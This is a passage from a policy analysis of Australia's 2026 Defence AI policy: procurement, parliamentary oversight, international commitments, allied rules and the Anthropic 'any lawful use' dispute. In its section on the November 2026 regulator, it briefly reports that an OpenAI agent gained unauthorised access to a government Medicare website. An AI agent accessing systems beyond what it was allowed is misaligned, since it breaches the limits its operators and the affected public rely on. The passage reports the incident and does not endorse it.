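The second phase is the most important because Defence has the most bargaining power before it chooses a supplier. Goussac and Boulanin want requirements that are explicit, testable and suitable for a contract. "The system must be reliable" meets none of these criteria. A better requirement is "The system must label no more than 2 in 100 civilian trucks as military in the agreed dusk trials", which gives the company a target and Defence a reason to reject the product if it misses. With AI, the phases often overlap or repeat,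 so the contract should also allow Defence to run the trials again whenever the company retrains the model.

They also recommend that governments publish what they expect from suppliers, including documents, test methods and acceptable error rates. Defence's policy does not do this, but Defence could start from the contractor's plan that its scientists drafted in 2021.

Even with a good contract, Defence needs to be able to tell whether the company has met it. The SIPRI report calls for governments to keep an independent capacity to test suppliers' claims, and warns of too little technical knowledge, opaque systems and commercial secrets. Turillazzi similarly wants Defence to treat security clearances, technical careers and staff retention as part of AI governance. Retention matters because a right to see test results is of little use if the only person who understood them has left.

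Australia's small market also limits the terms Defence can demand. A local company that depends on Defence will accept strict terms if Defence pays for them, but a large AI company may give up the sale rather than reveal how it trained a model. Veñegas reports that Australian defence companies need commercial and allied customers to survive. Terms that only Australia demanded would make those customers harder to win, which is a good argument for agreeing on common terms with allies. Goussac and Boulanin want states to discuss procurement in international talks on military AI, partly so that no state has to solve these problems alone.

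Strict requirements can also keep Defence from buying useful systems. The May article on electronic warfare in The Strategist argued that personal accountability will discourage officials from buying systems that learn in the field, because nobody can fully predict how those systems will behave. Its author has a commercial interest in the matter, but the policy does create this incentive. Someone must answer for a jammer that an official buys and that blocks the wrong signals, but if the official rejects the jammer and a drone then kills soldiers it would have protected, no Accountable Officer has to explain that decision, because there is no system to be accountable for.

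The article proposes holding people accountable for how well they tested and supervised such systems, much as soldiers are accountable for whether they behaved reasonably. That would be a sensible way to assign blame, though someone should still have to explain a bad outcome. Officials could also record why they rejected a system and the danger of going without it.

Goussac and Boulanin have since written *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence in Australia* (2026) for the special issue of the Australian Army Journal that Assaad and colleagues edited. The same issue includes Taylor Kate Woodcock's *Industry Development of Military AI* (2026). In their introduction, the editors ask who should bear the consequences of a greater appetite for innovation and risk, and answer that in war it is too often the innocent. Suppliers and officials can take on some of that burden beforehand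 by accepting slower deliveries and more expensive tests.

### The August 2026 innovation strategy

The government launched a ten-year Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy in Adelaide on 4 August 2026. Artificial intelligence is one of its six priorities, as Cyber Daily's *Artificial intelligence a key area of Australia’s 2026 Defence Innovation* (2026) reported. The others are autonomous systems, quantum technology, undersea warfare, high-energy lasers, and long-range fires and hypersonic weapons.

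Ministers' and officials' statements on the strategy's launch were mostly about speed and cooperation, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Defence IS&T Strategy 2026 launched* (2026). The launch included no new requirements for responsible AI or for suppliers. Mark Hammond, the Chief of the Defence Force, said the strategy would get technology to personnel sooner through "a balanced approach to risk" and a culture of rapid experiments that allows Defence to "fail fast". Tanya Monro, the Chief Defence Scientist, described closer joint design with companies and universities, and stronger research security.

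The March policy still applies to this work because it covers research and design for Defence's use. Failing fast is compatible with the policy as long as failures happen where they can do little harm, such as when a prototype mislabels trucks on a test range and its designers learn from the error. The pressure to cut testing short comes later, when a promising prototype is popular with the troops and the remaining tests would take another six months. Closer work with companies could help if Defence's testers and lawyers take part from the start. If only scientists and engineers are involved, the Accountable Officer who takes over the prototype may discover too late that nobody kept the records needed to accept its risks.

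AUKUS, Australia's security partnership with Britain and the United States, will provide an early test of the policy. On 30 May 2026, the three countries' defence ministers announced the first signature project under Pillar II, the partnership's advanced technology program. The project will develop AI-enabled payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles, with the first deliveries expected from 2027, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II*. Before Australia puts one of these payloads into service, an Australian official will have to document and accept its risks, even if foreign companies designed it and hold most of the test results. Defence should therefore negotiate access to those results while the payloads are still in development.

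## Oversight by Parliament and independent bodies

The Defence AI Centre is supposed to monitor compliance with the policy from inside Defence. For outside oversight, the Department of Defence lists several parliamentary committees, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor and the Auditor-General. All of them existed before the policy, which gave them no new powers, and none specialises in military AI. They can ask questions, publish what they learn and recommend changes, but they cannot order Defence to change or withdraw a system.

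| Body | What it can demand | Access to classified material | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Standing Committee on Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade | Witnesses and documents | In private, if ministers agree | Two inquiries that covered AI or autonomous systems |
| Senate committees on foreign affairs, defence and trade | Witnesses, documents and answers about spending | Not at estimates hearings, which are public | Can raise AI at any estimates hearing |
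| Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | Evidence on intelligence agencies' administration and spending | Yes, but it cannot review particular operations | Considered agencies' AI in its review of 2022–23 |
| Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security | Documents, sworn answers and entry to agencies' premises | Yes | A preliminary inquiry in 2024 |
| Independent National Security Legislation Monitor | Witnesses and documents | Yes | Reviews laws, so a departmental policy is outside its usual work |
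| Auditor-General | Documents, answers and entry to premises | Yes, but some must stay out of public reports | Audited AI governance at the tax office in 2025 |

These powers are weaker in practice. A minister can refuse a committee's request by claiming that disclosure would harm the public interest, and Parliament seldom insists. Parliament also has no vote on sending the ADF to war. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Government's response to the inquiry into international armed conflict decision making* (2023), the government welcomed the finding that such decisions belong to the executive. In 2024 the government introduced a bill for a statutory defence committee with better access to classified material, but the policy's list does not include such a committee.

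The bodies' responsibilities also leave gaps. Suppose the Australian Geospatial-Intelligence Organisation used Magpie, the fictional vehicle-labelling tool, to list military vehicles, and an Army brigade attacked a bus that had been listed by mistake. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security could examine how the organisation made the list, but has no jurisdiction over the brigade. The Auditor-General could check whether the Army bought and tested Magpie properly, but would not normally judge a strike. A parliamentary committee could ask about both the organisation and the Army, but would probably get a general answer.

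Defence left the Inspector-General of the ADF off its list, though this separate office outside the chain of command could investigate the brigade. The office led the inquiry into alleged unlawful killings by Australian special forces in Afghanistan.

### The joint committee's two inquiries

The joint committee has done the most detailed public work on military AI. Its defence subcommittee reviews Defence's annual reports and chooses themes to examine. It completed its inquiry into the 2022–23 annual report in November 2024, and the inquiry's report includes a chapter on AI.

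The Parliament of Australia chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* reports that Defence told a parliamentary subcommittee its priorities for AI and autonomy included targeting, tracking and strikes, as well as logistics and intelligence. The 2026 policy's list of possible uses mentions neither targeting nor strikes.

Witnesses disagreed about whether existing law is adequate. The Australian Human Rights Commission wanted a ban on lethal technology that cannot work with an informed human in the loop. It argued that AI cannot understand the value of human life, so it cannot weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. Rain Liivoja replied that humanitarian law is a sufficient foundation, although some rules need to be reinterpreted. If an autonomous system caused a breach and no individual had the intent needed for a crime, the state would still be responsible.

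The subcommittee agreed with Liivoja and concluded that Article 36 reviews can deal with AI in weapons. It added that Defence would need tests to verify these systems before they enter service, designs that reduce automation bias, and training in the systems' limitations.

But the commission had also objected that states do not have to disclose the results of their reviews and face no consequences if they fail to conduct one. The subcommittee did not answer these objections. Even if the law is adequate, people outside Defence may have no way to tell whether Defence follows it. State responsibility does not solve the problem either, because it can require Australia to compensate another country without establishing which official made the mistake. The policy's rules on Accountable Officers do more to identify that official.

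A University of Queensland research group told the inquiry that Defence's AI policy had been "confused and convoluted". It asked Defence to be more open about who was responsible for the policy and to consult the public more. Defence has partly met the first request by naming the Defence AI Centre, but the 2026 policy does not mention public consultation. The chapter "strongly urges" Defence to keep meeting its legal obligations but makes no formal recommendation, so the government had little to accept or reject.

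The inquiry into the 2023–24 report began in November 2024 and lapsed when the House of Representatives dissolved for the 2025 election. According to Parliament of Australia's *Introduction* to the final report, the committee restarted the inquiry in August 2025 and held six more hearings. The relevant theme was originally titled "Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems, AI and their integration into the Joint Force". The new title dropped "AI", but the subcommittee still examined AI. A footnote in the policy uses the old title and treats the inquiry as unfinished, although the final report came out two months before the policy.

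Much of the evidence recounted in Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force* was about cost and production. Some witnesses thought Defence was buying too many sophisticated systems and too few cheap drones. Air Vice-Marshal Nicholas Hogan also said of the Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside crewed ones, that "we always have a person in control of it". The policy doesn't promise this, but if Defence's practice changes, a senator can quote Hogan's statement and ask why.

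The Parliament of Australia's final report, *Inquiry into the Department of Defence Annual Report 2023–24* (2026), made 23 recommendations, three of them about autonomous systems. Two concern cheap, expendable systems and faster production. The third is that the government should ensure that regulation of Defence's use of autonomous systems is "fit for purpose" and has due regard for humanitarian law. The recommendation includes no test for "fit for purpose", so the government could cite the March policy in response without changing anything.

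The government has been slow to answer these reports. The committee reported on Defence's 2021–22 annual report in September 2023. The response was dated January 2025, and Parliament's website posted it that July, 22 months after the report, according to Parliament of Australia's *Government Response* (2025). The House of Representatives expects a response within six months. In August 2025, nine months after the 2022–23 inquiry ended, the inquiry's web page still listed no response. It is unclear whether the government has since answered that report or the one from January 2026. If the response to the January 2026 report also took 22 months, it would arrive in November 2027, by which time Defence might have replaced many of the AI models it was using when the committee reported.

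Britain's House of Lords set up a committee solely to examine AI in weapon systems. The *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* report came within three months and addressed the committee's conclusions and recommendations one by one. A government can still reject the advice in such a reply, but it has to do so openly.

### The inquiry into AI at the intelligence agencies

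The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security can see far more than the joint committee, but oversees only the intelligence agencies. In January 2024, the office began a preliminary inquiry into AI at six of them, including the two inside the Department of Defence. It sent them written questions and followed up where necessary until April. The published report, *Preliminary Inquiry* (Jessup, 2024), found no concerns about legality, propriety or human rights.

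The agencies mainly used AI to help analysts make sense of large data sets. None was using it to act or make decisions autonomously, though a few wanted to explore more autonomous systems. Some had set up AI ethics boards, and some used AI to monitor and audit other AI models.

Jessup recommended that agencies keep adapting their governance and make their AI more transparent and easier to audit, especially if it became more autonomous. He also wanted them to keep talking to policymakers so that new AI rules would not prevent legitimate intelligence work. He argued that rules written for services to the public do not always suit covert work.

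The findings are reassuring about 2024, but the inquiry was meant only to decide whether a full inquiry was necessary. The report describes questions to the agencies but no independent tests of their systems. It rarely identifies which agency did what, so a reader cannot tell, for example, whether the Defence Intelligence Organisation had an ethics board. The inquiry ended almost two years before Defence published its policy, so it could not examine compliance with the policy.

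A new inquiry would need more technical work. The Inspector-General's office (IGIS, 2026) says in its transparency statement that it does not use AI in its oversight work, although it has begun exploring possible uses. Staff can inspect an AI system without using AI, but if a model summarised 5,000 intercepted messages a day and a reviewer could check 50 summaries, the reviewer would see only 1% and could easily miss a fault that affected one language or one kind of message.

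The intelligence committee's review of the agencies' administration and spending in 2022–23 also considered their use of AI and machine learning, as Public Spectrum reported in *Intelligence agencies optimise with AI solutions*. New Zealand's Inspector-General has published more than Australia's, first a research report on AI oversight and then a public summary of the New Zealand agencies' actual and planned uses (Horsley 2026, *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*). All this work concerns intelligence agencies, so it would not cover a targeting tool that only the Army uses.

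### Estimates hearings and audits

Senate estimates hearings, where senators question officials about spending, are the quickest way to ask Defence about a new policy. They take place several times a year and can cover almost anything that costs public money. Before the May 2026 hearings, *Defence Senate Estimates 2026* (Hellyer and Shoebridge, 2026) listed 13 sets of questions for "traditionally reluctant" Defence officials. The questions covered budgets, submarines, frigates and staffing, but not AI, although the policy was only two months old. Senators may have raised AI themselves.

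Hellyer and Shoebridge advise senators to get answers at the hearing, because officials who reply later in writing have time to craft something uninformative. That advice suits the AI policy, since a senator could ask questions with short factual answers, such as whether any Accountable Officer has refused to accept a system's risks, or how many systems entered service that year without a record of the handover.

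An audit would be slower but harder to evade. Hellyer and Shoebridge describe a recent audit of the program to extend the life of Australia's Collins-class submarines, which found that only one of five key design reviews had happened on schedule. Defence had spent A$693 million by February 2026, and the government has since largely abandoned the planned upgrades. Auditors could examine the AI policy similarly, by choosing 30 systems and checking whether each has an Accountable Officer, a signed acceptance of its risks and a training record for its users. They could identify missing records without settling difficult questions about machine learning.

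The Auditor-General's yearly report on major Defence projects is less likely to reveal problems with AI. The 2022–23 edition covered 20 projects worth A$58.6 billion, about 31% of Defence's acquisition budget, according to the Parliament of Australia's *JCPAA publishes report of inquiry into Defence 2022-23 Major Projects Report*. A tool like Magpie would be far too small to have its own entry, even if its mistakes were dangerous. Hellyer and Shoebridge write that the future of the yearly report is uncertain.

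### How much Defence should publish

The policy does not commit Defence to publishing anything about compliance. There are good reasons to keep some of this information secret. If Defence disclosed that Magpie makes many more mistakes at dusk, an enemy would move its vehicles at dusk. Publishing details of an ally's tool might reveal the ally's sources, and the ally could respond by sharing less. Staff may also report fewer near misses if they expect the reports to be published.

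These reasons are much weaker for totals that name no system. If Defence announced that 9 of its 120 AI systems had no Accountable Officer, it would be embarrassed and would probably appoint the missing officers, but the announcement would help an enemy very little. A sudden jump in the totals might point to a new program, but Defence could round the figures or publish them a year late.

Defence has its own reason to publish more, because its policy describes public trust as "critical" to realising AI's potential. The US Navy already gives legislators details of sensitive programs. Hellyer and Shoebridge point out that it supports its budget requests with some 500 pages of shipbuilding milestones and schedules, including those for its most secret submarines.

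Published figures would be more credible if someone outside Defence checked them. Defence could give the Auditor-General a classified compliance report each year, and the Auditor-General could publish a short opinion on its accuracy. This check also has limits. In 2018, the Attorney-General ordered the Auditor-General to omit parts of an audit of the Hawkei, an Army vehicle, from the public version. Readers still knew that material was missing and who had ordered the omissions.

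### The AI regulator announced in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory safety standards for frontier AI companies and a regulator to enforce them. In June, an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government website with Medicare statistics, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September, as Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and report incidents quickly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The regulator could impose significant penalties.

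As announced, these duties apply to the companies that develop frontier models, not to Defence, which is only a customer. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that the government had not set a date for introducing the legislation. The bill could therefore still include special rules for models that companies supply to the military.

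Defence could benefit indirectly. An Accountable Officer deciding whether to accept a frontier model's risks could read an independent evaluation if the regulator or the company shared it. If the model misbehaved for a civilian customer, the company would have to tell the government, which could warn Defence. Neither would help with Magpie, because the small company that makes it does not develop frontier models.

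The announced standards would also leave a gap when Defence runs a frontier model on its own isolated network. The developer cannot report a fault that it never hears about, and the standards would not require Defence to report one. Defence might then know about a dangerous fault in a model that civilian agencies also use, without the regulator knowing. Parliament could use the new law to require Defence to notify the regulator of such faults in confidence.

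## International commitments and the rules of Australia's allies

The Department of Defence presents the March 2026 policy as Australia's way of implementing three international texts on military AI: the 2023 Call to Action, the 2024 Blueprint for Action and the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. None of them is a treaty. A state that endorses one makes a political promise, and no international body checks whether the state keeps it. It is still fair to judge the policy by these texts, because Defence chose them as its own standard.

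The first two commitments came from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands hosted the first summit in The Hague in February 2023, and more than fifty states, including the United States and China, endorsed its short Call to Action. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in September 2024. About sixty states endorsed its more specific Blueprint for Action, but China did not.

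The United States launched the Political Declaration at the Hague summit and issued the final version that November, with a list of measures that endorsing states should take. EX2's *Australia joins declaration on safe and responsible AI* describes these as practical measures on lawful use, training and safeguards.

### What Australia promised and what the policy contains

| Commitment | Source | What the policy contains | Result |
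|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI in line with international law | All three | The lawfulness requirement | Met |
| Keep people responsible for what AI does | Call to Action, Blueprint | Accountable Officers | Met |
| Reduce unintended bias | Blueprint, Declaration | The principle on bias and harm | Met |
| Give each system explicit, well-defined uses | Declaration | The principle on reliability | Met |
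| Have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses | Declaration | An official for every system, but no minimum rank | Partly met |
| Train users and approvers, including against automation bias | Declaration | Training for users | Partly met |
| Let defence staff audit methods, data and documents | Declaration | Traceable outputs and a chain of custody inside Defence | Partly met |
| Test throughout the life cycle and monitor systems that keep learning | Declaration | Testing and ongoing assurance, but no rule for learning systems | Partly met |
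| Detect misbehaviour and respond, for example by shutting the system down | Declaration | Provisions for the risk of failure | Partly met |
| Publish information about implementation | Declaration | The policy itself | Partly met |
| Govern the quality and protection of data | Call to Action | A reference to Defence's data strategy | Absent |
| Consider how AI could better protect civilians | Declaration | Nothing specific | Absent |
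| Keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons | Blueprint | Nothing | Absent |
| Stop AI from helping to spread weapons of mass destruction | Blueprint | Nothing | Absent |

The policy meets the declaration's general commitments better than those that require measures that can be checked, such as a course on automation bias or a way to switch a system off. A state can meet the general commitments on paper with a written statement.

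Defence goes further than the declaration by requiring an Accountable Officer for every system, since the declaration's provision on oversight covers only high-consequence uses. But the declaration calls for senior people to oversee those uses, and the policy sets no minimum rank. Either the Chief of Army or a mid-ranking design authority could accept the risks of a targeting tool. Defence could fix this by adding one line that sets a minimum rank for weapons and for software that recommends targets.

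Defence's training may go further than its written policy. The declaration's training commitment covers people who approve the use of AI as well as those who operate it, and the Defence AI Centre's course for senior leaders could reach those who approve it. Public information doesn't show whether the course covers automation bias.

The lack of a requirement that operators be able to shut a system down matters more. A team could satisfy "provisions for the risk of failure" with a fallback, such as analysts who can label drone video by hand if Magpie stops working. A fallback like that would not stop a loitering munition that has started to pick the wrong targets. The declaration gives disengaging or deactivating a system as an example of an adequate response. For a weapon that its operators cannot reach by radio, the response would have to be automatic, such as a timer that ends the mission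 or a boundary that the weapon cannot cross. A good project team would include such a safeguard even though the policy does not require it, and the lawyers might insist on it.

Australia's silence on nuclear weapons is a shortcoming even though it has none, because the Blueprint refers to human control over actions that inform nuclear decisions as well as those that carry them out. Australia and the United States jointly run Pine Gap, a facility near Alice Springs that helps to detect missile launches. If the two countries used AI there to sort real launches from false alarms, its output could reach an American president who had minutes to decide how to respond. Defence could promise that a person would check such a warning before anyone passed it on, without revealing anything about how the facility works.

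States that endorsed the declaration also agreed to release appropriate information about how they implement it. Australia began to do so by publishing its policy, but the policy describes intentions and gives no figures on compliance.

### The 2026 summit in Spain

The third REAIM summit met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, a month before Defence published its policy. Of the 85 countries present, 35 endorsed the summit's closing text, including Britain, France, Germany and South Korea. The United States and China did not endorse it.

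It is unclear whether Australia endorsed it. The policy lists only the 2023 and 2024 texts, which could mean that Australia did not join. But Defence seems to have largely finished the document in 2025 and may not have updated the list. Defence could state which international texts it now follows when it first revises the policy.

American support for international commitments on military AI has weakened. The policy's most detailed international source is a declaration that the United States wrote in 2023 and promoted to dozens of other governments. By 2026, the United States was declining to endorse a similar text. Australia's commitment still stands because Australia made it to every endorsing state, but Australia can no longer assume that its main ally will press others to keep theirs.

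### Australia in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Australia discusses autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI in different forums. In its August 2025 submission to the UN, the Australian Government left autonomous weapons to a group of experts in Geneva and recommended REAIM, the Political Declaration and the General Assembly's committee on disarmament for everything else. It did not want the discussion to expand so far that it became "inaccessible and diffuse". It also encouraged states to share their national policies, as Australia did seven months later. The submission recognised the need for strict controls on exports of military technology, but Defence's policy does not mention exports, so it would not apply if Magpie's maker sold the tool to a foreign army.

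Because of this division, the Geneva talks do not cover software that only recommends targets. Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not help a commander who has 90 seconds to judge such a recommendation.

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. Since 2024, the expert group has worked on a "rolling text", a draft set of elements for a future agreement. The draft would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the design and use of others. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

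Australia has been active in these talks. In a 2025 speech, published by the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands as *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* (2025), the Dutch chair named Australia as one of four "Friends of the Chair" who help consult other states. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), five countries, led by Russia, made ten or more contributions each at the March 2026 session, and Australia was the most active of the rest.

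Australia has been slow to support a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2023, it told the General Assembly that "the time is not yet ripe" to negotiate a binding one, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (April 2025), a briefing by the campaign group SafeGround, reported that Australia still insisted new international law was not required.

Australia has mostly argued in public about which forum should deal with autonomous weapons. In May 2025, it spoke for 21 states, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, at UN consultations in New York. In that statement (Australian Mission to the United Nations, *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025), Australia called the Geneva group the best chance of an outcome that every state could accept. It argued that a process outside the group "would take us backwards rather than forwards".

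Four months later, Brazil told the Geneva group that 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists 39 parties to the convention and three observers. New Zealand is on the list, but Australia, Britain and the United States are not. The statement uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is softer than the "meaningful human control" that many campaigners want. In November 2025, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted an updated version on behalf of 44 states, again without Australia.

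Australia may have stayed out of Brazil's September statement because it thinks existing law and careful weapon reviews are enough, or because it does not want rules its AUKUS partners reject. Its preference for Geneva does not explain its absence, because nine of the 20 states it had spoken for in May, including France, Germany and Sweden, signed the statement and wanted to negotiate in the same forum that Australia had defended. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* makes this point about Britain, which has also repeatedly called the CCW its preferred forum. Membership of an American alliance does not explain Australia's absence either, because 16 NATO members signed. Australia may also have thought the draft unfinished, but Brazil's statement accepted that it was and proposed to settle the remaining points in negotiations.

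By Automated Decision Research's count, 46 states had backed negotiations by the end of 2025. Another 26 did so in March 2026 and four more in September, bringing the total to 76. Seventy of these were a majority of the convention's parties. The expert group adopted its final report in September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report describes what an autonomous weapon is, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch adds that Russia and the United States, among others, weakened the text.

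### The November 2026 review conference

The expert group's mandate ended in 2026, so the convention's members had to decide at their November review conference what to do next. Seven states, including New Zealand but not Australia, had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). The Peruvian diplomat who was to chair the relevant committee then suggested 30 days over two years, with a draft by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) also reports that 163 countries had voted in late October for a General Assembly resolution on the subject.

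The conference produced much less than that. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) follows the text through the conference's last two days. On Thursday evening, delegates were discussing "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone present could explain. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still said that states would negotiate an instrument containing prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

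States therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without settling whether it would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view it more negatively. Løvold, writing for a newsletter from Lex International, a group that advocates for a treaty, is harsher. He blames Russia and the United States and does not mention Australia.

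The result weakens the argument that Australia made in May 2025. The great advantage of the Geneva talks is that the major military powers take part, and a treaty that included them all would be worth far more than one without them. But if any of them can stop the talks from even using the word "negotiate", Australia may wait a long time for such a treaty. Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

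Australia joined the treaties on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, although the United States did not. States negotiated both outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The cluster munitions treaty expressly lets its members take part in military operations with countries that still use the weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons could include a similar clause, so staying compatible with American forces is not a decisive reason for Australia to reject one.

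For now, the policy has to work without an agreed international limit on autonomy. A binding two-tier protocol would set one. Quoll, for example, is the fictional loitering munition that attacks armoured vehicles without its operator's approval. Today its Accountable Officer can choose any lawful control model. Under the protocol, Australia's lawyers would first have to decide whether Quoll belonged to a prohibited class. If it did not, the protocol might still limit which types of target it could attack or how long it could search for them. The lawyers already impose a similar restriction by approving Quoll only for open country and 15 minutes at a time. Australia can relax that restriction whenever its lawyers agree, but it could not relax one set by a treaty.

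### How the allies' rules compare

Defence would lose little by following its closest allies, because it has already borrowed from them. Britain's five principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Australia's principles cover the same five subjects, and one has the same heading.

The American principles of 2020 require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Australia's requirement that staff exercise "informed judgement and care" is close to the American wording on responsibility. But Australia's policy has no equivalent of "governable", which requires that people be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. The Political Declaration, which took much of its content from the American principles, also includes this requirement.

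NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and revised its AI strategy in 2024. Because Australia is a NATO partner rather than a member, the principles do not apply to it, but Australian staff encounter them whenever they work in a NATO headquarters.

| | Australia | Britain | United States | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Departmental policy | Mandatory directive within the ministry | Directive 3000.09, mandatory within the department, for autonomy in weapons | Political commitment by members |
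| Named officials | An Accountable Officer for each system | A Responsible AI Senior Officer in each major organisation | Senior officials who approve certain autonomous weapons | None for individual systems |
| Risk levels | None | Ethical risk assessments | Extra approval for autonomous weapons outside listed exceptions | None |
| Testing | In proportion to risk | Verification, validation and assurance | Realistic trials, including against an enemy that adapts | Testing and assurance through the life cycle |
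| Weapon approval | Article 36 review | Article 36 review | Legal review, plus a senior policy review for some weapons | Left to each member |
| Published progress | None on compliance | A progress report in 2025 | An implementation plan in 2022 | A revised strategy in 2024 |

No ally has put its rules into legislation. All of these texts depend on a ministry or an alliance to enforce its own instructions, so they differ mainly in how precise the instructions are and who has to carry them out.

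The most useful comparison is with Britain's directive, JSP 936, which the UK Ministry of Defence issued as version 1.1 in November 2024. It states at the start that "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks recommended practice. Australia's policy does not explain how binding its own "must" is. JSP 936 has chapters on suppliers, assurance and the stages of an AI system's life. It also covers the governance of "non-sovereign" AI, which Australia's policy does not address even though Australia buys so much from abroad.

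The British ministry did not expect its staff to comply at once. Its cover note describes the directive as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Under the note, an organisation that cannot meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. The first steps were to list the AI already in use or planned, talk to the Responsible AI Senior Officer and write an implementation plan. Australia's Department of Defence could have addressed much of the criticism about implementation by attaching a similar note to its own policy in March 2026.

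Britain's Responsible AI Senior Officer looks after the use of AI across a whole organisation, including whether training meets its needs, while Australia's Accountable Officer answers for a single system. If Britain bought Magpie, its senior officer might notice that five projects were all short of people who could test image-recognition models, whereas five Accountable Officers in Australia might each discover the shortage separately. But if Magpie mislabelled a bus, investigators would identify who had accepted the risk sooner under Australia's arrangement. Defence could have both advantages by asking each service to appoint one official who sees all of its AI systems.

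Like Australia, Britain refuses to list acceptable AI systems. Under its directive, compliance depends on how a system does its job rather than what the job is, so an idea that is irresponsible in one design could be responsible in another. This is a sound reason not to ban whole categories too quickly. But Britain requires meaningful human control in every design, and Australia has no comparable minimum.

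The directive also provides for a review at least every two years, so the first was due by November 2026. Australia has set no date for reviewing its policy.

The United States separates its general AI principles from its rules for weapons. The 2022 implementation plan assigned tasks to put the principles into practice, such as training staff and changing how the Pentagon buys AI. Directive 3000.09 is narrower but has more force. It requires a small group of the Pentagon's most senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. Some weapons are exempt, including systems that defend a base against incoming attacks while an operator supervises. The review was still required in September 2026, when Wood and Hamilton proposed ways to speed it up.

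Australia's policy has no equivalent of the senior review. Its Accountable Officer takes legal advice but otherwise decides alone, even when the system is an autonomous weapon of a kind Australia has never used. A second decision by the Chief of the Defence Force and the Secretary would be slow, but Australia would need one so rarely that the delay would do little harm.

### "Any lawful use" and the Anthropic dispute

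In January 2026, the US Department of War (the Pentagon) issued an AI strategy that puts speed first. Under the strategy, officials must write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services within 180 days. A supplier that agrees to this clause cannot use its own terms to rule out a lawful military use.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, refused. It already supplied the department and accepted most military uses, but it would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a public statement in February that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The department replied that the law and its own policies already governed both uses, and that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed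 forces could carry out.

The day after Amodei's statement, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors. OpenAI reached its own agreement with Hegseth's department at about the same time. Anthropic sued in March.

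Both sides had reasonable arguments. A developer may know better than military commanders how its model fails, and a contractual limit still applies when an officer under pressure wants to ignore it. But voters did not choose the developer, and armed forces cannot base their plans on a tool if its maker may forbid a use during a war. Both positions shared a weakness, because each left an important safeguard dependent on a commercial negotiation.

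Australia's policy does not mention suppliers' terms of use. Suppose Defence builds a planning tool on an American frontier model. If the supplier forbids a use Defence needs, the tool may fail during an operation, or Defence may break its contract without noticing. If the supplier accepts every lawful use, the only limits left are those Defence sets itself. An Accountable Officer should therefore record the supplier's terms among the system's limitations. Where a supplier's limit is sensible, Defence should copy it into the control model so that it still applies if the supplier drops it or Defence changes supplier.

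The dispute also shows how quickly a model can become unavailable for political reasons. The US government could order a model removed from an American tool that an Australian headquarters relies on, even if nobody in Australia objected to the model. The policy's requirement for provisions against failure should cover this, and the simplest way to test those provisions is to run an exercise with the model switched off.

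### Shared systems under AUKUS Pillar II

These differences affect AUKUS Pillar II, whose first signature project is a set of AI-enabled payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles. In a hypothetical example, one payload carries a model that distinguishes submarines from whales, wrecks and fishing gear. Any shared payload would raise much the same questions.

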